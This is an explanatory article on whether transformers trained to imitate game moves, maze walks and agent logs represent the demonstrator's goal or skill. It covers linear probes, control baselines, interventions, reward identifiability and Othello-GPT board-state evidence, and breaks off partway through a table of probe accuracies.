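# Do imitation-trained transformers represent the demonstrator's goal or skill? Evidence from probes

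## How models learn by imitation and how probes read them

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Given a sequence of symbols, it outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next. Researchers have also trained transformers solely to predict the next move in move lists from Othello and chess games, paths through mazes and logs of software agents' actions. A network trained this way is an imitation-trained model, and the player or agent whose recorded actions it learns to predict is the demonstrator.

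Demonstrators usually have a goal. A chess player tries to win, with more or less skill, and someone walking a maze tries to reach an exit. A bare list of moves contains neither the goal nor the skill. A network trained to imitate those moves may still represent the goal or skill in its activations, the numbers it computes internally, or it may represent only the state of the board or maze. Researchers investigate this mainly with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from the activations. Much of this work is motivated by safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the hope that knowing how a model works internally will make dangerous behaviour easier to detect and control.

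### From a game to a loss

Transformers read tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so the game must first be written as a sequence of tokens. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used ordinary chess notation (e.g. 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3) and made each character a token. The vocabulary has 32 characters, and a game is at most 1,023 characters long. Othello needs only one token per move, because a move is just the square where a disc is placed. A maze can be written as a list of which cells connect, followed by the cells of a path in order. An agent's trajectory is written as an alternating list of states and actions.

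Training then minimises the next-action loss:

L = −Σₜ ln p(actionₜ | historyₜ)

Here the history is everything in the sequence before step t, and p is the probability the model assigned to the action the demonstrator took. The step adds 0.69 to the loss if p is 0.5, 0.11 if p is 0.9, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. When a move takes several tokens, their log probabilities add, so ln p(Nf3) = ln p(N) + ln p(f | N) + ln p(3 | Nf).

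This sum does not include reward. When a demonstrator blunders away a queen, the model lowers its loss by giving that move a higher probability. In *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) describe the general method, usually called behavioural cloning, alongside two related methods that, unlike cloning, do involve reward. Offline reinforcement learning also works from recorded data, but it looks for actions that earn high reward, even if the demonstrator never behaved that way. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind the demonstrations, which is hard because infinitely many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

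A network might represent the demonstrator's goal because doing so could help it predict the next token. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that if distinguishing two contexts makes the next token easier to predict, training will push a model to distinguish them. For example, two walkers bound for different exits take different turns at the same junction, so a model that has inferred each walker's exit from their earlier steps will predict both better. This incentive doesn't guarantee that the model will represent the goal, since a simpler cue, such as the direction of the last few steps, may provide most of the same improvement.

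### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length (512 in Karvonen's chess models), which each layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. The picture of layers communicating through a shared stream goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, which in a next-token model means earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

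h′ℓ = hℓ₋₁ + Attnℓ(hℓ₋₁)

hℓ = h′ℓ + MLPℓ(h′ℓ)

so the stream at any depth equals the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers so far have written. After the last layer the network turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so what layer 3 computes is still there at layer 6 unless a later layer cancels it. A probe at layer 6 can therefore pick up information that no later layer uses. No operation in the stream singles out individual coordinates, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a property may lie along any direction, spread over all 512 numbers. This is why probes use weighted sums of the numbers instead of inspecting them one at a time.

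### Training a linear probe

Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the intermediate layers of networks and called them probes, an early and influential example according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). The recipe has changed little. Freeze the network, run it over some thousands of games, and save the residual-stream vector a at a chosen layer and position. Attach a label to each saved vector: what stood on square c2 at that moment, say, or which exit the walker eventually reached. Then train

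p = softmax(W·a + b)

where W has one row of weights per possible label. Each row produces a weighted sum of the activations, b adds a constant, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Only W and b change during training. Finally, test the probe on games it has not seen. Karvonen used 10,000 games to train the chess probes and another 10,000 to test them, all of them outside the network's own training data.

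In an invented example, a network has learned to predict the steps of people crossing a room with a blue door in the east wall and a red door in the west wall. Its residual stream holds two numbers, which at one moment are (1.0, 0.5). The probe's weights are (1, 1) for blue and (−1, 0) for red, with no constant, so the scores are 1.5 and −1.0, and the softmax gives blue a probability of 0.92. Over 200 held-out moments, one per walker, the probe picks the correct door 178 times, or 89%.

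The probe's 89% doesn't show that the network represents where people are going, because it is quite compatible with a network that stores the last step and nothing about doors. Of the 200 walkers, 160 were bound for the blue door, so answering "blue" every time scores 80%. A rule that doesn't use the network, "blue if the last step went east, otherwise red", gets 174 right, or 87%. The probe gets only four more right. Even if it corrected four of the rule's mistakes and added none of its own, that could be chance, since a fair coin lands heads four times in a row once in sixteen tries. A better test would keep only walkers who have just stepped north, half of them bound for each door, and would give the competing rule their earlier steps as well. If the rule stayed near 50% there and the probe still scored 89%, the difference would be worth explaining.

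### Baselines and control labels

Belinkov (2021) makes the same complaint more generally in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, arguing that a probe score of 87.8 can't be called high or low without something to compare it with. One comparison is with always guessing the most common label. Another is with a classifier that works from the raw input or a simpler encoding of it, and the probe in the invented room failed this comparison. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether test questions leaked into a model's training data, requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that anyone can build from surface differences alone.

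Researchers also train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The activations of such a network still carry information about the input, and a probe can recover a surprising amount of it. In Karvonen's untrained chess networks, probes classified about three quarters of the squares correctly, so only accuracy above that level can be attributed to what the network learned.

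The remaining standard control changes the labels. If a probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the property, its score on the real labels partly reflects its capacity to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

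| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The MLP rows show non-linear probes, which put a hidden layer between the activations and the answer, softmax(W₂·ReLU(W₁·a)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets a probe combine facts in ways a weighted sum cannot. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of "facing east" and "carrying a key" is true from a separate number for each. The larger MLP beat the linear probe by a tenth of a percentage point on the real tags and by more than twenty points on the nonsense tags.

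Extra probe capacity is a particular problem in board games because the list of moves determines the full board. A large enough probe could in principle replay the game itself and report a perfect board from activations that hold only the moves. Karvonen points out that the board is not a linear function of the input, so success with a linear probe is better evidence that the network computed the board. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the board is absent, because a property can be present in a form that no weighted sum recovers. In Othello models, researchers found the board with non-linear probes before anyone found it with linear ones. Belinkov also reports a dissenting view from Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. They may well be right about information in that sense, but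 a move list also holds all the information about the board, so this estimate can't show whether the network computed it.

Control labels have weaknesses too. They are meant to isolate the probe's own capacity, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one, so control accuracy also depends on the activations. The method also needs inputs that recur, as words do, and most board positions in a long game never recur. A more recent version ties the random labels to place in the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it for probes on a language model's written-out reasoning, where early positions had the positive label more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. Games have the same problem,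 since the number of moves played reveals much about how full the board is.

### Information that the network does not use

A probe can pass all of these controls and still find a property that is irrelevant to the network's predictions. In experiments that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes sometimes recovered the property anyway.

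Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a starker case. They used a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps a running probability for each hidden state, and the correct output can be calculated exactly from these probabilities. A plain least-squares linear probe recovered these probabilities with a mean squared error below 0.0001, and a version fitted on part of the data also did very well on held-out sequences. But when the researchers pushed the activations along the directions the probe had found, the network's output hardly changed.

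The cause lies in the fitting. If n examples go into the fit, the weight that the probe puts on a principal direction of the activations is

w = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

where λ is a penalty on large weights. Plain least squares sets λ to zero. A direction along which the activations barely vary then gets an enormous weight for the faintest correlation with the target, and a single direction of almost no variance held 91.5% of this probe's squared weight. With a suitable penalty the probe decoded about forty times worse, but it steered the network mostly as theory predicts. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions and not by accuracy. Their theory covers probes that predict a continuous quantity. Nobody should assume that it carries over unchanged to the softmax probes common in work on games, though the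 warning about accuracy does.

### Interventions

An intervention changes the activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as expected. The simplest is vector addition, also called steering:

h̃ = h + αv

The steering vector v can be a row of a probe's weights, or the average activation in one set of games minus the average in another, and α sets the strength. If v stands for "bound for the blue door" and the network uses it, adding v should make eastward steps more probable and subtracting it should make them less probable. Steering with too large an α is not informative because it can break the model. Karvonen's chess models, for example, began to produce illegal moves and random characters. Researchers can also delete the part of the activation that lies along v. Worse predictions afterwards suggest that the network relied on that part, but unchanged predictions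 are only weak evidence that it didn't, since a copy of the information may survive elsewhere. Barez and colleagues caution that even a steering vector that produces the desired behaviour can disturb several features at once and work through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

Activation patching reduces that risk by inserting values the network produced on another input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. *PatchLens* (2026), an account for non-experts, describes three runs, because the second prompt also needs an unpatched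 run for comparison.

The test can only detect the effects of what differs between the two prompts. In the invented room, a suitable pair would be two walkers on the same square with different destinations. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda note that when either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting just one changes nothing, so both can appear to play no role.

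### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only properties that researchers have labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, works without labels. It converts each activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds h from the few that are active. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where D is the part of the network that rebuilds h. To interpret a feature, researchers look for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common.

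That last step is interpretation, and it can go wrong in the same ways as probing. A feature that is active for walkers near the blue door may track the door, the wall or the last step east. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which features from sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks, where labels do exist.

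## What would count as a representation of a goal

Every probe needs labels. Labels for a chess board are easy to agree on, because anyone can check whether a knight stands on f3. To label a goal, researchers first have to separate it from the other things that shape a demonstrator's moves, such as its location, its skill and its next intended action. A simple mathematical model of a demonstrator makes most of these distinctions.

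### The noisily rational demonstrator

Suppose a demonstrator in world state s, with goal g, picks action a with probability

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β·Q_g(s, a))

Q_g(s, a) is a score for how well action a serves goal g from state s, including what the action makes possible later. The demonstrator takes action a with probability exp(β Q_g(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same exponential over all available actions. Researchers call such a demonstrator noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe noisy rationality as the assumption behind the method that had by then mostly replaced earlier ways of inferring rewards from behaviour.

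The goal determines how each action is scored. A chess player trying to win and one trying to lose would give the same blunder opposite scores. Skill is the parameter β. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best-scoring action approaches 1.

Value belongs to a state and a goal together, since a position that is good for White is bad for Black. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain the same choice formula for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. In their version the value of a state is

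V_g(s) = (1/β) ln Σₐ exp(β·Q_g(s, a))

which comes close to the score of the best available action when β is large.

These formulas don't include a plan. A demonstrator that works out its scores by looking several moves ahead would behave identically to one that has memorised the same scores, so the moves alone can't show whether a demonstrator planned them.

The model treats mistakes as random, whereas people go wrong in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of the same kind make any inference that assumes random noise unreliable. For example, a novice might overlook every knight fork, a pattern that adding random noise to good play would not produce. Skill also has no natural unit in this model, because doubling every score and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged.

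### Inferring a goal in a corridor

For example, suppose each walker in a long corridor has either the left end or the right end as its goal, with equal probability, and each step goes towards that goal with probability 0.8. (If a step towards the goal scores 1 and a step away scores 0, this is the formula above with β = ln 4, or about 1.39.) The world state is the walker's current cell. A network receives the starting cell and the steps so far, and has to predict the next step.

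Before the first step, the chance of a step right is 0.5. A step right is four times as likely from a walker bound for the right end (0.8 against 0.2), so two of them in a row make the odds 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 for the right end, a probability of 16/17. The chance that the next step also goes right is then

(16/17 × 0.8) + (1/17 × 0.2) ≈ 0.76

A step left at this point would bring the odds back to 4 to 1. The predicted probability of a step right can't go above 0.8, however long the walk, because even a walker known to be heading for the right end sometimes steps left. A predictor that ignored goals would have an average loss of 0.69 per step, and one that was given the goal would average 0.50. Inferring the goal brings the loss below 0.69, and closer to 0.50 as the walk goes on.

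When every walker starts from the same cell, the odds depend only on the walker's current cell. Each step right multiplies the odds by four and each step left divides them by four, so a walker d cells to the right of the start has odds of 4 to the power d. A probe that predicts the walker's goal from a network's activations may therefore be decoding only the cell, and higher accuracy on the same data would not reveal this.

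When walkers start from random cells, a walker's current cell no longer determines the odds on which end it is bound for. If one walker goes straight from cell 8 to cell 10 and another goes straight from cell 12 to cell 10, the odds favor opposite ends by at least 16 to 1. The current cell still gives some information about the goal, because walkers bound for the right end gradually collect in the right half of the corridor. A careful test would therefore also balance left-bound and right-bound walkers within each cell.

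Even then, the network might hold only a count of steps right minus steps left, and nothing that should be called a goal. The count carries the same information as the odds only when all walkers are equally skilled. Suppose a symbol at the start marks each walker as careful (0.9) or careless (0.6). Two steps right then give odds of 81 to 1 for a careful walker but only 2.25 to 1 for a careless one, so a network needs more than the count to predict well.

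### Goals that every demonstrator shares

If every walker heads right, the chance of a step right is 0.8 from the beginning, and a network can output 0.8 without inferring a goal from the history. More generally, if a population has a single goal g*, its behaviour P(a | s, g*) depends only on the state. Training can then build the goal into the weights as part of a fixed rule for turning states into moves, and no activation has to encode it. A probe would also be uninformative, because every example has the same label and the probe's constant term alone would score 100%.

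The goal barely varies in ordinary chess game records, since nearly all players want to win. Each move could be labeled by which side the player wants to win, White or Black, but whose turn it is determines that label, so a probe could get it right by detecting whether the number of moves so far is odd or even. Skill does vary among players who want to win, which is why researchers can train a probe for it on the same games.

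If the training data also included games by players trying to lose, representing a player's goal would help a network predict that player's later moves. In a position with twenty legal moves, one of which gives away the queen, someone moving at random gives it away 5% of the time. A weak player who wants to win should do so less often than that, and a player trying to lose far more often. One lost queen is poor evidence, since beginners lose queens too, but several in a row, at a rate well above random, would suggest that the player is trying to lose. Researchers would also have a label for the goal that differs between players facing the same position.

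The argument is about what training requires, so it doesn't rule out something goal-like in networks trained on ordinary chess. Such a network might well compute whether a move leads to checkmate. But that quantity changes from position to position, so it should be called a value or a plan rather than a goal.

### Belief states

The corridor suggests that a good predictor will track a goal whenever the goal varies and affects the next step. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general theory. They assume that a hidden Markov model generates the data, meaning a process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each move. The running probabilities that the best predictor keeps for the hidden states, as in the experiment by Emneby and colleagues, make up its belief, η. When symbol x arrives,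 the belief becomes

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. In the corridor, the hidden state is the goal, which never changes, so the update multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of the observed step under that goal, then divides by the total. A step right turns (0.5 left, 0.5 right) into (0.1, 0.4), which becomes (0.2, 0.8) after the division. A second step right gives about (0.06, 0.94), the same 16 to 1 odds as before.

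Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states, then fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the correct beliefs about the hidden state. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle, and the map recovered it, even when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the regression was not producing a fractal from just any 64-dimensional data.

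Their other experiment bears more directly on goals, because different goals often lead to the same next action. Two people walking to different rooms, for example, may both have to leave by the same door. The process in this experiment emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, and many of its 36 belief states imply the same next-symbol probabilities. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, against 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. These differences affect later predictions, which would explain why a network trained only to predict the next symbol retains them. However, the information was spread over several layers, so a probe on any single layer would have missed much of it.

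For Othello and chess, Shai and colleagues suggest that the belief state is the board, because the board determines how likely every continuation is. That holds only if all the players are alike. If some are trying to lose, or some are much stronger than others, two games can reach the same board but have different likely continuations, so the best predictor has to track the player as well. Shai and colleagues make a similar point about language models, treating their many users as separate components of the process that a model must use context to tell apart.

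This gives a reason to expect networks to represent inferred goals, but the theory describes an optimal predictor, and real networks fall short of that. The processes had three to five hidden states, whereas for a realistic board game the full list of probabilities would have more dimensions than the residual stream. A network would have to compress the list, and nobody can predict what it would discard. Optimal prediction also doesn't require a linear representation, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task without one.

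The architecture may matter too. Shai and colleagues expect the same geometry in other kinds of network, but Brenner, Knösche and Scherf, in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), found that transformers predicting walks on a grid compute map-like coordinates, while recurrent networks of similar size solve the task without them. Networks can therefore predict well while storing the information in different ways.

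Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks use the beliefs. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested this in 45 other transformers, of about 4,000 parameters each, in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. In their task, a cause takes one of two values, and two clues each match it with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. Each clue should therefore move the log-odds of the cause by ln(p/(1−p)), as each step does in the corridor. They found a direction in the residual stream that recorded which value the evidence favoured. Pushing activations along it changed the predicted cause. It also changed the prediction for the clue still to come, by about the amount that Bayes's rule requires given the change in the cause.

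This worked even in a context where training had never required the network to infer the cause from both clues, although the networks underestimated the combined strength of two agreeing clues there. The direction recorded only which way the evidence pointed. A later normalisation step added the extra confidence when two clues agreed, so a probe for the exact odds could have failed on a network that predicted them reasonably well. The cause appeared as a visible symbol in every training example, whereas an agent's goal may never appear in a log of its behaviour.

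Other studies test whether a network represents separate hidden variables in separate places. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) covers processes made of independent parts, and *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents that react to one another. Its agents are small random automata, each receiving the other's output as its input. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent's hidden state with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to the values the new belief implies, though this kind of steering worked less well on some other processes.

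The hidden states in these experiments are internal memory, so the result shows that a network can track agents separately, but not that it tracks their goals. The separation can also disappear when data are missing. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs, the best predictor's beliefs no longer split by agent and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. Many behaviour logs are similarly incomplete, and a network trained on them may have no separate direction for a goal.

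### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Belief-state theory takes the hidden variable as given. With real demonstrators, researchers have to choose that variable, and behaviour alone doesn't determine the choice. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use the term "degeneracy" for the existence of many rewards that fit the same behaviour. The simplest example is a reward that is equal in every state, which makes any behaviour optimal.

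Assuming a noisily rational demonstrator helps less than one might hope. Cao and colleagues prove that even someone who knows the policy exactly (how likely each action is in every state), along with the amount of noise, can choose any value function v and find a reward to match:

reward(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·(average v of the next state)

Here π is the policy and γ, the discount factor, sets how much less later rewards count. In a corridor of ten cells with two possible steps in each, the reward consists of twenty numbers. The policy gives only ten, one probability per cell, which leaves ten degrees of freedom in the reward. Cao and colleagues also show that observing demonstrators with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with sufficiently different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant.

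Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the demonstrator's rationality is known. They split a policy into a reward and a planner that turns the reward into actions. Any reward then fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A walker who wants to reach the left end with β = 1.39 behaves exactly like one who wants to reach the right end but has β = −1.39 and so reliably picks the worse step. A planner could also produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

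Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not work either, because the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. A planner that just reproduces the behaviour takes hardly longer to describe than the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of human wants and biases would be long. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a pair about as simple as the original. They conclude that any inference of human preferences needs assumptions that observation cannot supply.

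This is less damaging for probes than it looks, because the experimenter built the walkers in the corridor and can label each one with the end it was heading for. The probe will also find the same direction whether its label reads "wants the right end" or "perversely avoids the left end". But the network's variable might not represent a goal, since the network could separate the two groups only by whether they step right or left. A new environment can distinguish a goal from a stepping direction, for much the same reason that it helps in Cao and colleagues' theorem.

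With human demonstrators, the goal labels rest on assumptions, because nobody recorded what a chess player, for example, wanted on a given move. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, that an agent that keeps missing a target may have the goal of reaching it but lack the ability. They take this as a reason to examine a network's internals as well as its behaviour.

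### Rewards computed from output probabilities

There is an apparent shortcut. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward function, and that nobody needs a probe to find it. A network's raw output scores, called logits, become probabilities through the same softmax that turns Q into action probabilities for a noisily rational demonstrator. Li and colleagues therefore read the logits as Q and work backwards to a reward for each token:

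r(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text after adding token a, and α is a constant that plays the part of 1/β. Added up over a whole response, the V terms cancel except for the one belonging to the prompt. The total is α times the log-probability of the response, plus a number that is the same for every response to that prompt. For ranking answers to a question, then, this reward is just how probable the model finds them.

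Li and colleagues report that this reward works well as a training signal, beating methods in which a language model acts as judge. They also concede that nobody can recover the demonstrator's true reward this way, even from perfect knowledge of the policy, because of the ambiguity described above. For example, adding the same number to every logit at one step changes V at that step but not the probabilities, so the next-token loss doesn't determine the per-token reward.

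The formula yields a reward even for a network that predicts a biased coin, so a computable reward is weak evidence of a goal. If heads comes up 80% of the time, setting α = 1 and V = 0 gives heads a reward of −0.22 and tails −1.61, although the coin has no goal. In chess, the reward would reflect players' mistakes as well as their goals. If 40% of novices fall into a trap and 10% find the right move, the formula applied to a network that imitates them well gives the blunder the higher reward, even though all the novices wanted to win.

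The shortcut is defensible if all the demonstrators are noisily rational and share a goal. An accurate imitator's logits then equal β·Q, apart from an arbitrary constant at each step, so the network could fairly be said to represent action values scaled by skill. This equality fails when the data contain several goals. After two steps right in the corridor, the network should give odds of 3.25 to 1 on another step right, but the odds are 4 to 1 for a walker bound for the right end and 1 to 4 for one bound for the left end. Action values calculated from the network's odds would therefore be wrong for both walkers.

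Being able to compute something from a network's outputs isn't enough to show that the network represents it. Anyone can compute the board position from a list of chess moves, but nobody concludes that the list represents the board. To count as representing a goal, the network itself should compute a quantity that distinguishes goals, and its later steps should use that quantity to choose the action. A reward calculated from the output probabilities doesn't qualify, because the network has already finished its computation by then.

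### What "general agents contain world models" proves

A well-known theorem can seem to settle the matter from the other side. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal as an input, such as "reach state A, then state B", and that succeed at many such goals almost as often as the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's policy then determines the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. If P is one of those probabilities, the error in the recovered value is at most

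√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. For P = 0.5, a flawless agent that can handle 51 subgoals gives an error of at most 0.1. The proof works by setting the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and noting which one its first action pursues. The choice reveals which goal is easier to achieve, and enough of these choices reveal the probabilities.

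The theorem concerns knowledge of the environment. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and a policy, and Richens and colleagues derive the world model from a policy and a goal. Since the theorem takes the goal as given, it can't show that a network has inferred one. It also doesn't cover a network that only predicts recorded moves, which takes no goal as input and need not be good at achieving one.

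It also doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered model to plan, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge. In that respect, their world model resembles the reward computed from logits, since both are functions of the policy. The world model is much better evidence of learning, though, because it can be checked against the true transition probabilities. However, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent can have a policy that contains no information about those probabilities if the agent considers only the immediate next outcome.

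### Four tests

A claim that an imitation-trained model represents its demonstrators' goals should pass four tests:

1. The goal varies across the data, including between demonstrators in the same world state.
2. A probe decodes it better than a baseline that works from the state and the history of actions.
3. Changing the representation redirects the predicted behaviour towards the new goal.
4. The decoding and the redirection still work in situations absent from the training data.

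The goal of winning at chess fails the first of the four tests because it is the same in every game, so a probe has no varying label to predict. A goal written in the prompt does vary, but the prompt is then part of the history, and a probe may find only a copy of the words. Goals that a model must infer can in principle be put to all four tests. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) decoded subgoals of this kind from models of agents moving between coloured locations.

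A useful baseline for a probe is a simple one. A network can infer an unstated goal only from the history, so a sufficiently powerful classifier given the same history could match any probe. In the corridor, after three steps, guessing the goal from the last step alone is right 80% of the time. The best possible guess, which follows the majority of the steps, is right 89.6% of the time. A probe that scored 85% would be using more than the last step, and one that scored 97% on a large sample would point to a leak in the labels. The corridor is too easy a setting for this test because no probe can beat a simple count of steps there. Walls and detours would help, because steps towards the same goal would no longer all point the same way.

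Redirection can also mislead. If adding a vector makes steps right more probable, the network may now be predicting a walker with a different goal, or the vector may only have changed the output directly. Richens and colleagues also warn that intervention tests can be circular, because expecting behaviour to change consistently already assumes much of what the test is meant to establish. This risk is smaller when researchers state the expected change beforehand and the network could fail to produce it. Such a failure occurred with the probe of Emneby and colleagues, which had almost no effect when used for steering even though its decoding was almost perfect.

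New situations best distinguish a goal from a habit. Suppose someone closes the corridor just to the right of a walker and opens a bypass with its entrance three cells to the left. A network that represents the right end as this walker's goal, and has learned from other walks how bypasses work, should now predict steps left. Changing the represented goal to the left end should make the network predict that the walker will pass the entrance and keep going left.

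## Board state in Othello models

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and the player with more discs at the end wins. A game log lists only the squares played, so finding the board state means working out every flip from the order of the moves.

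Networks trained on Othello game logs provide the best-known evidence that training on next-move prediction can produce a representation of the world state. They are also a useful contrast when looking for represented goals, because the demonstrator in the most studied dataset had no goal.

### A network trained on random games

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move without giving it the rules or the board. On new games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on unseen games was still 0.02%.

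Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty never got more than 79.6% of squares right, while non-linear probes reached 98.3%. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the concern that the non-linear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The same non-linear probe scored under 75% on an untrained network, which counts against this explanation.

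The stronger evidence came from interventions. Suppose Black is to move, with a black disc on E4, a white disc on D4 and nothing on C4. Black may play C4, because that traps D4. To make the network treat D4 as black, Li and colleagues' method takes the activation vector h at the latest move and adjusts it by gradient descent until the probe reads "black" on that square:

h ← h − α · ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's loss when the desired board is the correct answer, and α is the step size. The next layer brings in information from earlier positions, which still implies that D4 is white. In one example from Li and colleagues, this restored an edited disc to its original colour one layer later. They therefore repeated the edit at every remaining layer, and the network stopped reverting it. With D4 black, a disc on C4 traps nothing in the direction of D4, so the probability of C4 should fall sharply unless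 another line makes the move legal.

An edit's error count is the number of moves wrongly included in or omitted from the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. If an edit removes one legal move and creates another, a network that still predicts the original legal moves makes two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data could not have included these boards, so the network must apply something like the rules to whatever board it represents.

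### The "mine" and "yours" code

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the non-linear probes are unnecessary when squares are labelled relative to the player about to move. On Black's turn a black disc counts as "mine" and a white disc as "yours", and on White's turn the labels swap. In the same network, the accuracy of linear probes for these labels rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer to 99.6% near the end. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) obtained almost identical figures from a network they trained themselves.

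Percentage of squares classified correctly, by layer:

| Network and probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Untrained, non-linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Trained, linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
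| Trained, non-linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
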